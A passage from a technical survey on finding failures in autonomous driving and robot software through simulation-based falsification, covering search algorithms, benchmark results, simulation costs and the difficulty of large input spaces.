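average total reward after this seed + c × √(log N / n)

where N counts the visits to this moment, n counts the uses of this seed, and c sets how strongly the search favours seeds it has rarely used. Now and then it adds a new random seed, but never lets the number of seeds exceed k × N^α. With k = 1 and α = 0.5, for example, a moment with 100 visits has at most ten seeds. Without this limit the search would keep trying new seeds and learn little about any of them. When it reaches a moment outside the tree, it finishes the run with random seeds, and the result updates the averages along the path. Because every attempt runs from take-off point to end, the method saves simulated runs but not simulated time within a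 run.

The failure was a near mid-air collision, a breach of the 500-foot and 100-foot separation rule described earlier. Lee and colleagues searched encounters involving two and three aircraft and reported the likely near misses to the developers. In tests on a prototype, the tree search was clearly better than random sampling at finding near misses and at finding likely ones. Engineers later applied the method to a version of ACAS X for small drones, for which a near miss means coming within 50 feet horizontally and 15 feet vertically.

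*The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) describes a reward for ACAS X that has no distance term and gives an infinite penalty to any run that ends without a near miss. This removes the need to weigh the terms against each other, but all safe runs then get the same reward, so the search has no guidance until it finds its first failure. Lee and colleagues report that a good measure of miss distance can greatly speed up the search.

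Some encounters end badly whatever the software does, so Lee and colleagues also ran two simulators side by side, one with ACAS X and one with TCAS, and gave both the same seeds. The reward favoured runs in which the aircraft came too close with ACAS X but not with TCAS. A developer can use the same set-up to check whether a new version of driving software fails where the old one did not.

Koren and Kochenderfer replaced the tree with a neural network for their crosswalk test, in which the car starts between 26 and 44 m away at 8 to 14 m/s. At each step the network receives its own previous disturbance and the starting conditions, and it uses a built-in memory in place of the simulator's state. One network covers the whole range of starting conditions, whereas earlier versions needed a separate training run for each. Each training batch still requires at least 1,000 simulated runs. Corso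 and colleagues describe reinforcement learning as often inefficient in its use of runs and sometimes brittle to train. However, it can handle long runs and randomness that the tester does not control.

### Changing the world and re-simulating the difference

Elimelech and colleagues object that most falsification tools assume the tester can set the signal the system receives, such as the speed of a car ahead. In a closed loop, camera and lidar images depend on the car's earlier actions, so a tester who set them directly would soon produce impossible sequences. Elimelech and colleagues instead treat the environment as the input, and the simulator generates the images as the car drives through it. They posted this approach as a preprint in 2024 and published it in 2026.

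They then search with a tree, a method they call *meta-planning*. Each node is a complete run and the world it took place in, and each branch is a small change to that world, such as moving one obstacle. In the version that did best overall, 80 per cent of the steps start from the run that came closest to a collision. The other 20 per cent start from the run whose obstacles most resemble a randomly drawn layout, which keeps the search from settling too early.

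A small change often leaves the beginning of a run the same. Suppose the car in the example starts 100 m away from the pedestrian and drives at 10 m/s for 8.5 s before she steps out 15 m ahead. If the tester changes her clothing, those 8.5 s stay valid and the simulator continues from there. Lowering the sun would alter the first camera image, so nothing could be reused. Elimelech and colleagues make this distinction, and change only things that the car can observe from some places but not others.

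The simulator can find when the change becomes visible by regenerating the sensor readings along the old path and comparing them with the stored ones. This skips the vehicle physics and the neural network, but in a photorealistic simulator, generating images may be a large part of the computation. Checking geometrically whether the moved object was within the sensor's view avoids generating those images.

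Their experiment used a simulated car on a winding track with three round obstacles. A neural network steered it from lidar images of 100 × 50 pixels, after training until its performance stopped improving. The search had to place the obstacles so that the car crashed. Each algorithm made 20 attempts on tracks of three lengths. These are the averages for the longest track:

| Algorithm | Runs until a crash | Control steps simulated | Steps per run |
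|---|---|---|---|
| Random placement | 240 | 21,726 | 91 |
| Genetic algorithm | 211 | 19,357 | 92 |
| Bayesian optimisation | 156 | 14,411 | 92 |
| Meta-planning, always from the closest run | 143 | 10,372 | 73 |
| Meta-planning with RRT | 110 | 7,518 | 68 |

The car received one command per simulated second, so random placement needed about six hours of simulated driving and the best method about two. Meta-planning with RRT needed 29 per cent fewer runs and 48 per cent fewer control steps than Bayesian optimisation. The reduction in control steps was larger because meta-planning reused the beginnings of runs. On the shortest track, where crashes were easier to find, the genetic algorithm and an unguided tree did worse than random placement.

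The comparison probably makes the new method look somewhat better than it is. The researchers ran Bayesian optimisation with default settings, after fixing the number of obstacles and describing their positions in a form it could handle. They also tested only one simple simulator with three movable objects. Elimelech and colleagues say they do not expect their method to perform best in every case.

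### What the tools achieve in competition

Most algorithms look good in the papers that introduce them. The annual ARCH-COMP competition compares falsification tools on shared benchmarks, and *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest results, for eight tools. The benchmarks include an automatic transmission, an engine fuel controller, a line of five cars, a fighter jet's ground-collision avoidance, a pacemaker and a steam condenser. All take a few numbers as input, such as throttle and brake, and none involves a camera. Each tool had ten trials per requirement and at most 1,500 simulations per trial.

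The table shows four requirements for the transmission. Each cell gives the number of successful trials out of ten and, in brackets, the average number of simulations in those trials. ARIsTEO searches a fast approximation of the model and checks the results on the original. CRLFal uses reinforcement learning and is limited to only 100 simulations. ForeSee combines tree search with CMA-ES. GLLMPro gets its inputs from the language model GPT-5.

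| Requirement | Random | ARIsTEO | CRLFal | ForeSee | GLLMPro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| stay in third gear for 2.5 s after shifting into it | 10 (1.5) | 10 (1.7) | 10 (13) | 10 (1.3) | 10 (1.7) |
| speed below 120 for 20 s | 0 | 0 | 10 (31) | 8 (473) | 10 (1) |
| if engine stays below 3,000 rpm for 30 s, speed below 50 for 8 s | 10 (472) | 4 (982) | 10 (53) | 10 (252) | 9 (317) |
| if engine stays below 3,000 rpm for 30 s, speed below 65 for 20 s | 10 (327) | 6 (568) | 10 (35) | 10 (149) | 8 (239) |

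Any method breaks the gear requirement almost immediately. Random search never broke the speed limit, while the language model broke it in its first simulation every time. The language model's advantage shrank when the car had to go fast at low engine speed, and on the last two rows random search succeeded more reliably than the language model or ARIsTEO.

The way the tester encodes the input can matter as much as the algorithm. Random search found a violation of a similar requirement for first gear in one of ten trials when the input format was unrestricted. When throttle and brake could jump every five seconds, it found one in all ten trials, after 21 simulations on average.

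Khandait and colleagues declare no winner. The teams ran the experiments on their own machines, several tried only part of the benchmarks, and some tools need tuning for each requirement. The ATheNA team, for instance, studied how each model works and wrote an additional score for each requirement.

None of the tools tested on the steam condenser found a violation of its requirement that the pressure stay between 87 and 87.5 during the last five seconds of a 35-second run. One synthetic benchmark was also never falsified. The tools may still have missed a violation, and one of them, Part-X, estimates how much of the input space violates a requirement. In the fixed input format, it put the share for the steam condenser between 0 and 0.0027 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. Its estimates need caution, because for the requirement that the five cars keep more than 7.5 units apart, Part-X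 found a violation in all ten trials but gave zero as both the lower and upper limits of the share.

### Finding the same failure repeatedly

The competition tools stop at their first counterexample, but letting a search continue may not reveal a different kind of failure. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, criticise falsifiers for settling on a single failure. In adaptive stress testing, the reward causes this. Lee and colleagues explain that once the search has found a failure, it puts all further effort into finding a more likely path to that failure.

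To calculate the effect in the example, we can keep the earlier probabilities for sun and clothing and assume that 5 per cent of pedestrians step out 12 m ahead of the car and the rest 15 m ahead. The car hits everyone who steps out 12 m ahead, but at 15 m it hits only those in dark clothing under a low sun.

| Failing run | Probability | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 12 m, ordinary conditions | 3.15% | −1.33 m |
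| 15 m, low sun and dark clothing | 2.85% | −2.33 m |
| 12 m, low sun and dark clothing | 0.15% | −5.33 m |

A search for the most likely failure returns the top row every time, so it never finds the slow detection at 15 m, which causes 36 per cent of all collisions. A search for the lowest score returns the bottom row, which combines the short distance with the slow detection. An engineer who sees only that run could easily blame one cause and overlook the other.

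Some searches counteract this by penalising runs that resemble earlier ones, or by accepting a new branch only if it differs enough from the rest of the tree. The tester then has to define resemblance, which raises the same difficulty as defining distance between states. Sampling methods instead aim to find a collection of failures. Corso and colleagues also describe a search for a *failure description*, a short rule about the disturbances that holds only in runs that fail. Two examples are "the sun is low and the clothing is dark" and "the pedestrian steps out at 12 m".

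## What a simulated run costs and how far a budget reaches

The searches in the previous section took from one run to more than a thousand to find a failure. A thousand runs of camera-based driving software can take more than a day on a graphics processor (GPU), so the time each run takes limits what any search algorithm can do.

### Where the time goes

A closed-loop run advances in short time steps, usually at least ten per simulated second. Each step has four parts:

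1. The simulator renders an image for every camera, and a scan for every lidar sensor, from the car's present position.
2. The driving software processes these data with its neural networks and plans a path.
3. A controller turns the path into steering and braking, and a physics model moves the car.
4. The simulator moves the other road users.

Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *FlashDrive*, timed such steps in AlpaSim, Nvidia's open-source simulator, which renders reconstructed real scenes. The driving model was Alpamayo 1.5, an open-source model with 10 billion parameters that writes a short line of reasoning before it plans. One step took 1.15 s. In a separate measurement, the model alone took 0.717 s, including 0.272 s to write the reasoning. Rendering and path optimisation probably account for most of the difference.

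Li and colleagues then sped up the model, partly by reusing its results for video frames it had processed in the previous step. This made the model 4.7 times faster but the whole step only 2.5 times faster, at 0.463 s, because the step also includes the simulator's own computation. The faster model also drove differently. Over 100 recorded scenes, its collision rate fell from 0.19 to 0.15, while its wrong-lane rate rose from 0.45 to 0.51. A tester who speeds up the model only in the simulator is therefore testing a slightly different driver from the one on the road.

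Other driving software needs much less computing. *Lao Siji* (2026) adapts openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, into a model that takes 0.042 s per frame on an older GPU. In its AlpaSim tests, the other road users replay their recorded movements, which takes little computing but means they do not react to the car.

If the car in the example starts 100 m from the pedestrian, the encounter lasts about ten seconds, or 100 steps. With Alpamayo that takes 115 s of computing. The number of runs a tester can afford is

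runs = budget / cost per run

The time per simulated run varies widely between robot tests. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (Parashar, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports about 83 s per evaluation in a photorealistic simulator where a robot arm must pick up a can, and 2 s in a simple simulator for a four-legged robot. The table assumes one GPU that simulates one run at a time.

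| Simulated test | Cost per run | Runs per day |
|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, simple simulator | 2 s | 43,200 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 after the speed-up, 10 s of driving | 46 s | 1,866 |
| Robot arm, photorealistic simulator | 83 s | 1,041 |
| Alpamayo 1.5, 10 s of driving | 115 s | 751 |

At 115 s per run, the 1,500 simulations that the ARCH-COMP competition allows per trial would take two days. Reconstructing real scenes takes additional time. In *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025) needed one to two hours of computing per scene, as long as 31 to 63 of the 115 s runs. A tester can then reuse the scene as often as necessary.

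### What can run in parallel

The steps of one run must be computed in order, because the camera image in each step depends on what the car did in the step before, such as whether it braked. Extra GPUs can shorten a step, for example by rendering several cameras at once, but they cannot run the steps in parallel.

Simulated runs don't depend on each other, so they can run on separate machines or overlap on the same ones. According to *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026), AlpaSim has separate services for rendering, driving software and physics, so one run can use the renderer while another uses the driving software. If rendering takes 0.4 s on one GPU and the driving software takes 0.7 s on another, a single run completes a step every 1.1 s and always leaves one GPU idle. Several overlapping runs together complete a step every 0.7 s.

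Whether a search finishes sooner with more GPUs depends on its algorithm. Simulated annealing uses the score of each run to choose the next, so 1,500 runs at 115 s each take two days however many GPUs are available. CMA-ES chooses its runs in batches, and the runs in a batch can be simulated in parallel. With 100 GPUs and batches of 100, the same 1,500 runs take 29 minutes and use the same total GPU time.

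The fastest photorealistic simulators rely on running many copies at once. Most use Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as many small coloured blobs fitted to photographs. *GS-Playground* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) renders 10,000 images per second at 640 × 480 pixels for 2,048 simulated robots on one GPU, or about five per robot. A single robot on its own gets 648. To reach these speeds, *GS-Playground* keeps only 30 per cent of the blobs in static scenes. *GaussGym* (2025) reports 100,000 simulator steps per second across 4,096 robots, with cameras that update ten times per simulated second and controls that update 50 times. *GS-Playground* lists *GaussGym* as lacking support for moving objects in its splatted scenes, which would rule out simulating a pedestrian stepping into the road.

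Driving scenes take longer. In *FlowSim*, Wu, Marcos-Ramiro and colleagues (2026) timed SplatAD at 0.13 s per step and OmniRe at 0.45 s. Both reconstruct recorded drives. DreamForge, which generates video of the road ahead, took 92 s to produce images for the next half second and 726 s for the next four seconds.

Simpler images take far less computation to draw. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026) describes Gigapixel, a simulator built to train driving software, which draws vehicles and pedestrians as plain boxes. It simulates 50,000 steps per second on one GPU, counting each vehicle's steps separately, and draws images about 1,000 times faster than the splatting simulator HUGSIM. At that speed, running a large driving model takes up most of the time, rather than rendering. But the simplified images cannot show weather, lighting, debris or unusual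 obstacles. Without a low sun or pedestrians in dark clothing, the only collision in the original table cannot occur.

### Searching in a crude simulator first

A tester can use a crude simulator to find failures and a detailed one to check them. Replaying the crude run may not be enough, because a small difference between the simulators can let the car stop in time. Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021), in *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, therefore start a second search from the crude failure. They use the *backward algorithm*, a method from reinforcement learning that starts from the end of an example run:

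1. Adaptive stress testing finds a collision in the crude simulator.
2. The detailed simulator replays the disturbances of that run, which gives a series of states to start from.
3. The adversary trains from a state ten steps before the end, when a collision is usually easy to provoke.
4. Whenever a batch of training runs contains a failure, the starting point moves four steps earlier, until it reaches the beginning.
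5. If the starting point moves back five times in a row without a failure, the algorithm discards the example as a *spurious failure*, here one that exists only in the crude simulator.

Koren and colleagues tested this on a car approaching a crosswalk at 11.2 m/s. They varied how the crude simulator differed from the detailed one from study to study, and counted the steps the search took to find a collision.

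| What the crude simulator simplifies | Direct search, detailed steps | Two-stage search, crude steps | Two-stage search, detailed steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps of 0.5 s instead of 0.1 s | 44,800 | 25,600 | 19,760 |
| Positions and speeds rounded to one decimal | 46,800 | 57,200 | 13,320 |
| No filter to smooth noisy measurements | 44,800 | 112,000 | 18,600 |
| No simulated lidar processing | 135,000 | 100,000 | 6,330 |

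The two-stage search used between 4.7 and 44 per cent as many detailed steps as the direct search, but it also needed crude steps. In the third study the two stages together took 130,600 steps, nearly three times as many as the direct search. That saves time only if a crude step takes less than 23 per cent as long as a detailed one, which is a fair assumption when only the detailed simulator renders images. Reusing the network trained in the crude simulator cut the detailed steps in the second and third studies to about 2,800, but Koren and colleagues also saw cases in which the reused network found no failure and a fresh one did.

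They then tried the method on DriveSim, Nvidia's simulator for industry. After 265,450 crude simulation steps, the search needed 4,060 DriveSim steps to find a collision. Those DriveSim steps took ten hours, or almost 9 s each. At that rate, the 44,800 steps of the first direct search would have taken four and a half days. The driver they tested was still a simple car-following rule, adapted to brake for pedestrians, so the ten hours do not include running a large driving model.

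The method can miss failures that have no counterpart in the crude simulator. A simulator without images might assume that the car takes 0.5 s to detect a pedestrian in any light. A search in it could find the collision with a pedestrian who steps out 12 m ahead, but miss the one with a pedestrian in dark clothing who steps out 15 m ahead in low sun. The second search would then start near the wrong collision. Koren and colleagues accept this bias because they want to find one likely failure, but they warn that it could lead to a serious underestimate of the total failure probability.

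### Spending cheap runs to choose expensive ones

Parashar and colleagues use the cheap system, the *proxy*, to decide which tests to run on the expensive one, the *target*. They do not assume that a proxy failure will also occur on the target. A small neural network learns from the few target tests already done to predict how badly a new scenario will go. The proxy then corrects the prediction. Around a candidate scenario, they take n scenarios with both a predicted target score ŷ and a proxy score s, and k more with only a proxy score:

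estimate = average of (ŷ − β × s) over the n scenarios + β × average of s over the k scenarios

β = k / (n + k) × covariance(ŷ, s) / variance(s)

This is a *control variate*, a correction that uses a quantity that needs little compute to reduce the noise in one that needs much more. Suppose higher scores mean more danger, and two scenarios have an average prediction of 0.7 and an average proxy score of 0.4. Eight further proxy runs nearby average 0.6. With β = 0.8, the estimate is 0.7 + 0.8 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.86. The estimate rises because the two scenarios were milder than their surroundings by the proxy's measure.

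The benefit depends on the correlation ρ between the proxy scores and the predictions. Even with unlimited proxy runs, the correction reduces the variance of the estimate by at most a fraction ρ², and it does not change any bias in the predictions.

To avoid finding the same failure repeatedly, the method first shortlists scenarios unlike those already tested. It keeps those whose estimated danger exceeds a threshold, sorts them into groups and tests one from each group.

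| Task | Proxy | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Planning a car's path | playback of recorded drives, open-loop | closed-loop simulation |
| Picking up a can with a robot arm | photorealistic simulator | a second one with different visuals and extra visual noise |
| Following speed commands, four-legged robot | simple physics simulator | the real robot |
| Detecting vehicles in images | synthetic copies of real scenes | the real images |

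Parashar and colleagues report finding up to twice as many failures as competing methods with the same number of target tests, though the gain was often smaller. In path planning, with 170 target tests, 32 per cent of the scenarios their method chose failed, against 23 per cent of randomly chosen ones. On the real robot, with 30 tests, about 60 per cent failed, against 50 per cent for an established method that also combines tests needing few resources with tests needing many. But the established method found none of the most severe failures, which made up about 20 per cent of the new method's tests.

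The proxy did not always help. In path planning, it correlated with the predictions at only about 0.15 in the regions with failures, so it could reduce the variance by about 2 per cent. Without the proxy, the share of failures was slightly higher, 35 per cent instead of 32, though the failures were a little less varied. In vehicle detection, where the correlation was about 0.5, the share of failures was 24 per cent with the proxy and 14 per cent when extra predictions replaced the proxy scores. A tester therefore has to check how well the proxy predicts the system it stands in for before relying on it, and that check uses up part of the budget for testing that system.

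### Leaving out or preparing the images

Driving software usually begins with an *encoder*, a network that turns camera images into features, which are arrays of numbers that later networks use to detect road users and plan. FlowSim, by Wu and colleagues, skips both the rendering and the encoder. It predicts the next features from earlier features, the map, the car's own motion, and the positions and movements of the road users. The rest of the driving software runs unchanged. A step of FlowSim takes 0.04 s for UniAD and 0.06 s for TransFuser, the two driving systems they tried.

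Replacing features from real images with predicted ones shifted UniAD's planned path by an average of 0.53 m when FlowSim predicted half a second ahead, compared with 0.31 m for images from SplatAD. At four seconds ahead, the shift was 0.66 m for FlowSim and 0.61 m for SplatAD, which by then also had to supply the earlier images that UniAD uses. For TransFuser, the shift was smaller with FlowSim (0.38 m) than with OmniRe (0.61 m). All these comparisons used recorded positions of the car and other road users. The only closed-loop test was one 5.5 s demonstration.

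A tester needs a new version of FlowSim for each encoder, and tests that use it are likely to miss failures inside the encoder. In the pedestrian example, FlowSim would receive the pedestrian's position directly but nothing about the sun or her clothing, so the planner would probably get features in which she is easy to detect. The time saved also depends on the software. For Alpamayo, removing all rendering and image encoding would still leave about 0.63 s of each 1.15 s step.

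Cao and colleagues keep the images but render them before the test, which they call *pseudo-simulation*. For each recorded scene, they render about 12 views from places the car might reach four seconds later. The software first plans four seconds of driving from the real images, and a simple simulator without images carries out the plan. The software then plans again from each rendered view, and the views closest to where the first plan ended count most towards the score. The 13 calls to the software can run in parallel, whereas eight seconds of closed-loop simulation take 80 calls in sequence.

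Across 83 planners, the resulting scores explained 80 per cent of the variation in closed-loop scores, compared with 70 per cent for the best open-loop test. These planners received exact positions instead of images, so the comparison does not cover errors in perception. In a separate check, one camera-based planner scored 62.3 on real images and 61.0 on rendered versions of the same views.

Such agreement helps a developer rank planners, but a falsifier has to find a particular run that fails. In pseudo-simulation the car follows each plan for four seconds, or 40 m at 10 m/s, without new sensor data. If the pedestrian steps out one second after the plan begins, the car hits her however quickly the software would have detected her.

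### Cheaper computing

Cheaper computing and faster simulators make more runs possible, but they may not end the shortage. Li and colleagues made a step 2.5 times faster, and Rowe and colleagues made rendering about 1,000 times faster by simplifying the images. However, a simulator that is ten times faster gives only ten times as many runs, while the number needed to try every combination of conditions can grow exponentially with the number of conditions.

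Each yes-or-no condition the tester adds to the sun and the clothing, such as rain, a dirty camera or an oncoming car, doubles the number of combinations. A simulator that is 1,000 times faster can therefore cover about ten more conditions in the same time. With 30 conditions there are over a billion combinations, and trying them all would occupy one GPU for almost four years even if each run took 0.115 s instead of 115 s.

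The objection is stronger for a guided search, because it does not have to try everything and a faster simulator may let it finish. Faster runs help much less when the score gives no guidance or the failure is very rare. Slower driving software can also use up the time saved. Alpamayo takes 17 times as long per frame as the adapted openpilot model, even on a newer GPU.

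## Why a large input space hides failures

The number of combinations grows faster still when each condition can take more than two values. Three parameters with ten values each, such as the sun's height, the car's speed and the pedestrian's distance, give 10³ = 1,000 combinations. At 115 s per run, one GPU can try them all in 32 hours. Suppose the tester instead resets two parameters, the pedestrian's walking speed and the error in the car's estimate of her position, at ten moments of the run. The scenario space then has 2 × 10 = 20 *dimensions*, or numbers the tester can set independently. Ten values for each give 10²⁰ combinations, which would take the same GPU about 360 trillion years.

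A search can find failures without trying every combination if they fill a sizable share of the space, but that share tends to shrink as the number of dimensions grows. A failure region that spans half of every axis fills 0.5³, or 1/8, of a three-dimensional space, but only 0.5²⁰, or about one millionth, of a 20-dimensional one.

Such a failure might occur under ordinary conditions, such as when the pedestrian walks faster than usual and the car places her too far to the left, at all ten moments. Each of these 20 conditions holds half the time, but all of them hold in only one run in a million. Random sampling would have a 0.14 per cent chance of finding the failure in the 1,500 runs that ARCH-COMP allows per trial. A cubic region has to span 79 per cent of every axis to fill even 1 per cent of a 20-dimensional space.

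### Signals, environments and parameters

Discussions of "the input space" often mix up three spaces of very different sizes.

| Space | In the pedestrian example | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor signals | every possible sequence of camera images | 622 million for one camera |
| Environments | every street, pedestrian and sky that could produce such images | no fixed number |
| Parameters | the sun and the clothing | 2 |

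The first figure assumes 1,920 × 1,080 pixels with three colour values each, and 100 images in a ten-second run. Almost every point in this space is visual noise that no street could produce, so nobody has to search all of it.

The space of environments has no fixed number of dimensions because a street can contain any number of parked vans. Elimelech and colleagues therefore describe an environment by a few global properties, such as the width of a track, plus variable-size collections of objects. Each obstacle on their track takes three numbers, two for its position and one for its radius. Three obstacles take nine numbers, while a single lidar image from the same test has 5,000 pixels.

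Developers limit the environments by declaring an *operational design domain*, the conditions in which the system is designed to work, such as certain roads, weather and times of day. Even so, *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) calls it impossible to list every conceivable driving situation.

The parameters are the numbers the tester varies, and their count can also be a misleading measure of the search's size. Parashar and colleagues searched a space of three dimensions for the four-legged robot, 19 for the robot arm and 384 for driving. The 384 numbers encode recorded driving scenes, which the method picks from a finite list. Using more numbers to encode each scene does not lengthen the list, so this search avoids the exponential growth, but it can only test scenes on the list.

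### When only a few dimensions matter

The counting argument assumes that every dimension affects whether the system fails, that the tester has to search all the dimensions together, and that the tester does not use earlier results to choose where to search next. Researchers have challenged all three assumptions.

If 18 of the 20 dimensions have no effect, a failure region that spans half the range of each of the other two fills a quarter of the space, and a handful of random runs will find it. *Adaptive and Safe Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions via One-Dimensional Subspaces* (2019) defines the *effective dimension* of a score as the number of dimensions left after removing the directions in which the score is constant.

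*Bayesian Optimization in a Billion Dimensions via Random Embeddings* (2013) explains that random search benefits from a low effective dimension without knowing which dimensions matter. Suppose a collision depends only on the sun's height and happens within a band covering 3 per cent of its range. A grid of ten values for each of three parameters takes 1,000 runs but tries only ten sun heights, so it misses the band seven times out of ten. A thousand random runs try 1,000 different heights and almost never miss it.

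The same work also uses *random embeddings*, which run Bayesian optimisation inside a random low-dimensional slice of the space. If a sheet of paper has the sun's height on the vertical axis and the van's colour, which has no effect, on the horizontal one, searching along a slanted line is enough as long as the line passes through every sun height before leaving the sheet. *Re-Examining Linear Embeddings for High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (2020) reports strong theoretical guarantees for such slices but mixed results in practice, and improves those results partly by adding bounds to the slice.

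None of this helps unless the effective dimension is small, because search effort still grows exponentially with it. *Automated Random Embedding for Practical Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Effective Dimension* (2026) notes that real tasks seldom satisfy the strict definition of effective dimension, and uses a relaxed one that lets the remaining dimensions have a small effect. In one of its examples, 50 dimensions capture the variation. A failure region that covers half the range of each of 50 dimensions fills less than one quadrillionth of the space.

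The relaxed definition is also risky for falsification. If the car stops 5 cm short of the pedestrian, a disturbance that adds only 10 cm to its stopping distance causes a collision. A dimension may also matter only in one part of the input space. Dirt on the camera might have no effect until a low sun shines on it, so a tester who tries it at noon would drop it from the search. Searching only a few dimensions works when those same dimensions decide the outcome everywhere, including near the failure.

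Software testing offers some evidence that a few conditions are usually enough to cause a failure. According to *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, a page from the US standards institute NIST, one or two parameters cause most software failures, and nearly all failures involve at most six. If no failure needs more than four conditions, the tester only has to try every combination of four in some run. Thirty yes-or-no conditions have 438,480 such combinations, but each run contains 27,405 of them, and 200 random runs leave only about one untried on average. At 115 s each, those runs take 6.4 hours, while running all the billion or so full combinations would take some 3,900 years.

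Driving fits this rule less well than ordinary software does. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) limits the rule to software whose behaviour does not depend on complex sequences of events. A closed-loop run is such a sequence, and its outcome may depend on whether the pedestrian hesitates just before or just after the car starts to brake.

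Testing only pairs of conditions is weaker still. *WM-Cov* (2026), a coverage measure for driving tests in simulators built on generative world models, counts single features and selected pairs of features. Suppose a better car avoids a pedestrian in dark clothing when the sun is low, and hits the pedestrian only if the camera is dirty as well. Four runs, one with none of these conditions and three with a different two each, give 100 per cent pairwise coverage without showing the collision.

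Warner and colleagues looked for a low-dimensional pattern in the collisions of their simulated truck. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a data set varies most, to the position errors in 300 failing runs. The sideways errors followed a consistent pattern, while the errors along the road varied more. The first three components explained only 40 per cent of the variance, but error sequences rebuilt from three clusters of components caused collisions in every scenario they tried. The most influential errors came just before the collision. All 300 runs came from adaptive stress testing, which tends to repeat one kind of failure, so a more varied set might not show such a simple pattern.

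### Splitting the scene into pairs

Another way to handle a large input space is to search parts of a scene separately. Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition*, tested a car turning left onto a two-lane road used by four other cars. They described each car by 15 positions, 15 speeds, two lanes and a turn signal that is on or off, which makes 900 states. Two cars have 810,000 joint states, and five have about 590 trillion, so they split the scene into four pairs, each with the tested car and one other.

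For each pair they used *dynamic programming*, which works backwards from collisions to compute the probability of failure v in every state:

v(state) = sum over disturbances of p(disturbance) × v(next state)

The value v is the probability that a run will end in a collision from its current state, so it is 1 in a collision and 0 once a run has ended safely. Suppose another car speeds up with probability 0.1, leading to a state with v = 0.5, and otherwise keeps its speed, leading to a state with v = 0.01. Then v = 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.059. To generate failures, the method picks each disturbance in proportion to its term in this sum, so it makes the other car speed up 85 per cent of the time. With exact values of v, every run it generates fails, and more likely failures appear more often. The calculation requires that the next state depend only on the current state and the disturbance,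 which rules out driving software with a hidden memory.

A small neural network then combined the four pair estimates for the full scene by taking a weighted average of them and a fifth estimate, which it learned from runs with all five cars. This method produced a collision in 22.2 per cent of its runs, excluding training runs. The rate was 0.11 per cent for ordinary random simulation and 0.27 per cent for the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly refits a simple distribution to the worst runs. Drawing all disturbances equally often produced collisions in 3.3 per cent of runs, but those failures were far less likely. In one collision, another car signalled a turn but drove straight on, and the tested car pulled out too early.

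Each of the four cars had seven possible disturbances per step, which makes 7⁴ = 2,401 combinations. To keep the search efficient, the researchers let only one car deviate at a time, which left 28, but they acknowledge that this rules out more complex failures.

Pair estimates can also miss a collision that happens only when three parties are present. Suppose the car in the example is allowed to steer around the pedestrian. With only the pedestrian in the scene, it moves into the oncoming lane and passes her. With only an oncoming car, it stays in its own lane. With both present, it crashes. Both pair estimates are zero, so their weighted sum is zero, and only the fifth estimate can reveal the failure. It can do so only if the data include runs in which the crash happens, and the pair estimates do not guide the search towards such runs.

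### Learning what failing runs look like

A search can also learn where failures lie in the input space and draw its runs from that region. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues, 2024) does this with a *diffusion model*, a neural network that turns random noise into realistic samples by removing the noise in small steps. Here the samples are disturbance sequences, and the network takes the desired robustness as an extra input.

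1. The tester simulates a batch of ordinary disturbance sequences, trains the network on all of them, and sets a threshold so that a fixed share of them, 30 or 50 per cent, scores below it.
2. The network generates new sequences, with requested scores anywhere between the threshold and failure.
3. The tester simulates these sequences and lowers the threshold to match their actual scores.
4. The network trains on all sequences so far that score below the new threshold, and the process repeats from step 2 until the threshold reaches failure.

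In the pedestrian example, the network might learn first from ordinary runs, then from runs in which the vehicle stops within a metre of her, and finally from collisions.

Delecki and colleagues tested the method on five problems. The first was a toy problem with two separate failure regions. The others involved a pendulum that a controller keeps upright against random pushes, a car crossing an intersection, a lunar lander with noisy sensors, and an F-16 fighter jet avoiding collision with the ground. They compared the method with the cross-entropy method and adaptive stress testing, giving all three the same number of simulations, 50,000 or 100,000 depending on the problem.

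For each problem, coverage is the share of 1,000 real failures, collected by random simulation, that had a generated failure close by. The last three columns give this coverage and, in brackets, the share of generated runs that failed, both in per cent.

| Problem | Dimensions | Failures per million random runs | Diffusion | Cross-entropy | Adaptive stress testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy | 2 | 3.5 | 98 (90) | 26 (18) | 11 (87) |
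| Pendulum | 100 | 210 | 90 (80) | 47 (60) | 12 (34) |
| Intersection | 96 | 200 | 88 (57) | 6 (88) | 5 (85) |
| Lander | 400 | 0.56 | 88 (67) | 0 (0) | 3 (91) |
| F-16 | 1,200 | 100 | 98 (69) | 34 (42) | 0.2 (41) |

A high failure rate with low coverage means that a method keeps producing the same failure. At the intersection, the cross-entropy method produced collisions more often than the diffusion model but found only 6 per cent of the variety of failures.

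The difficulty of a search depends on how rarely runs fail and whether the score leads towards failure. The number of dimensions matters only through these two factors. The F-16 result seems to contradict the counting argument, since 1,200 dimensions should make any search hopeless, but one random run in 10,000 already failed, so failures were not vanishingly rare. The lander has a third as many dimensions and fails about 180 times less often.

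The method also needs many runs. At 115 s each, 100,000 simulations take 133 days on one GPU, although each batch of 10,000 can run in parallel. Measuring coverage takes far more runs. Delecki and colleagues needed two billion random runs to collect the lander's failures, which would take 7,300 years at the same speed on one GPU, so nobody can check coverage this way for camera-based driving software.

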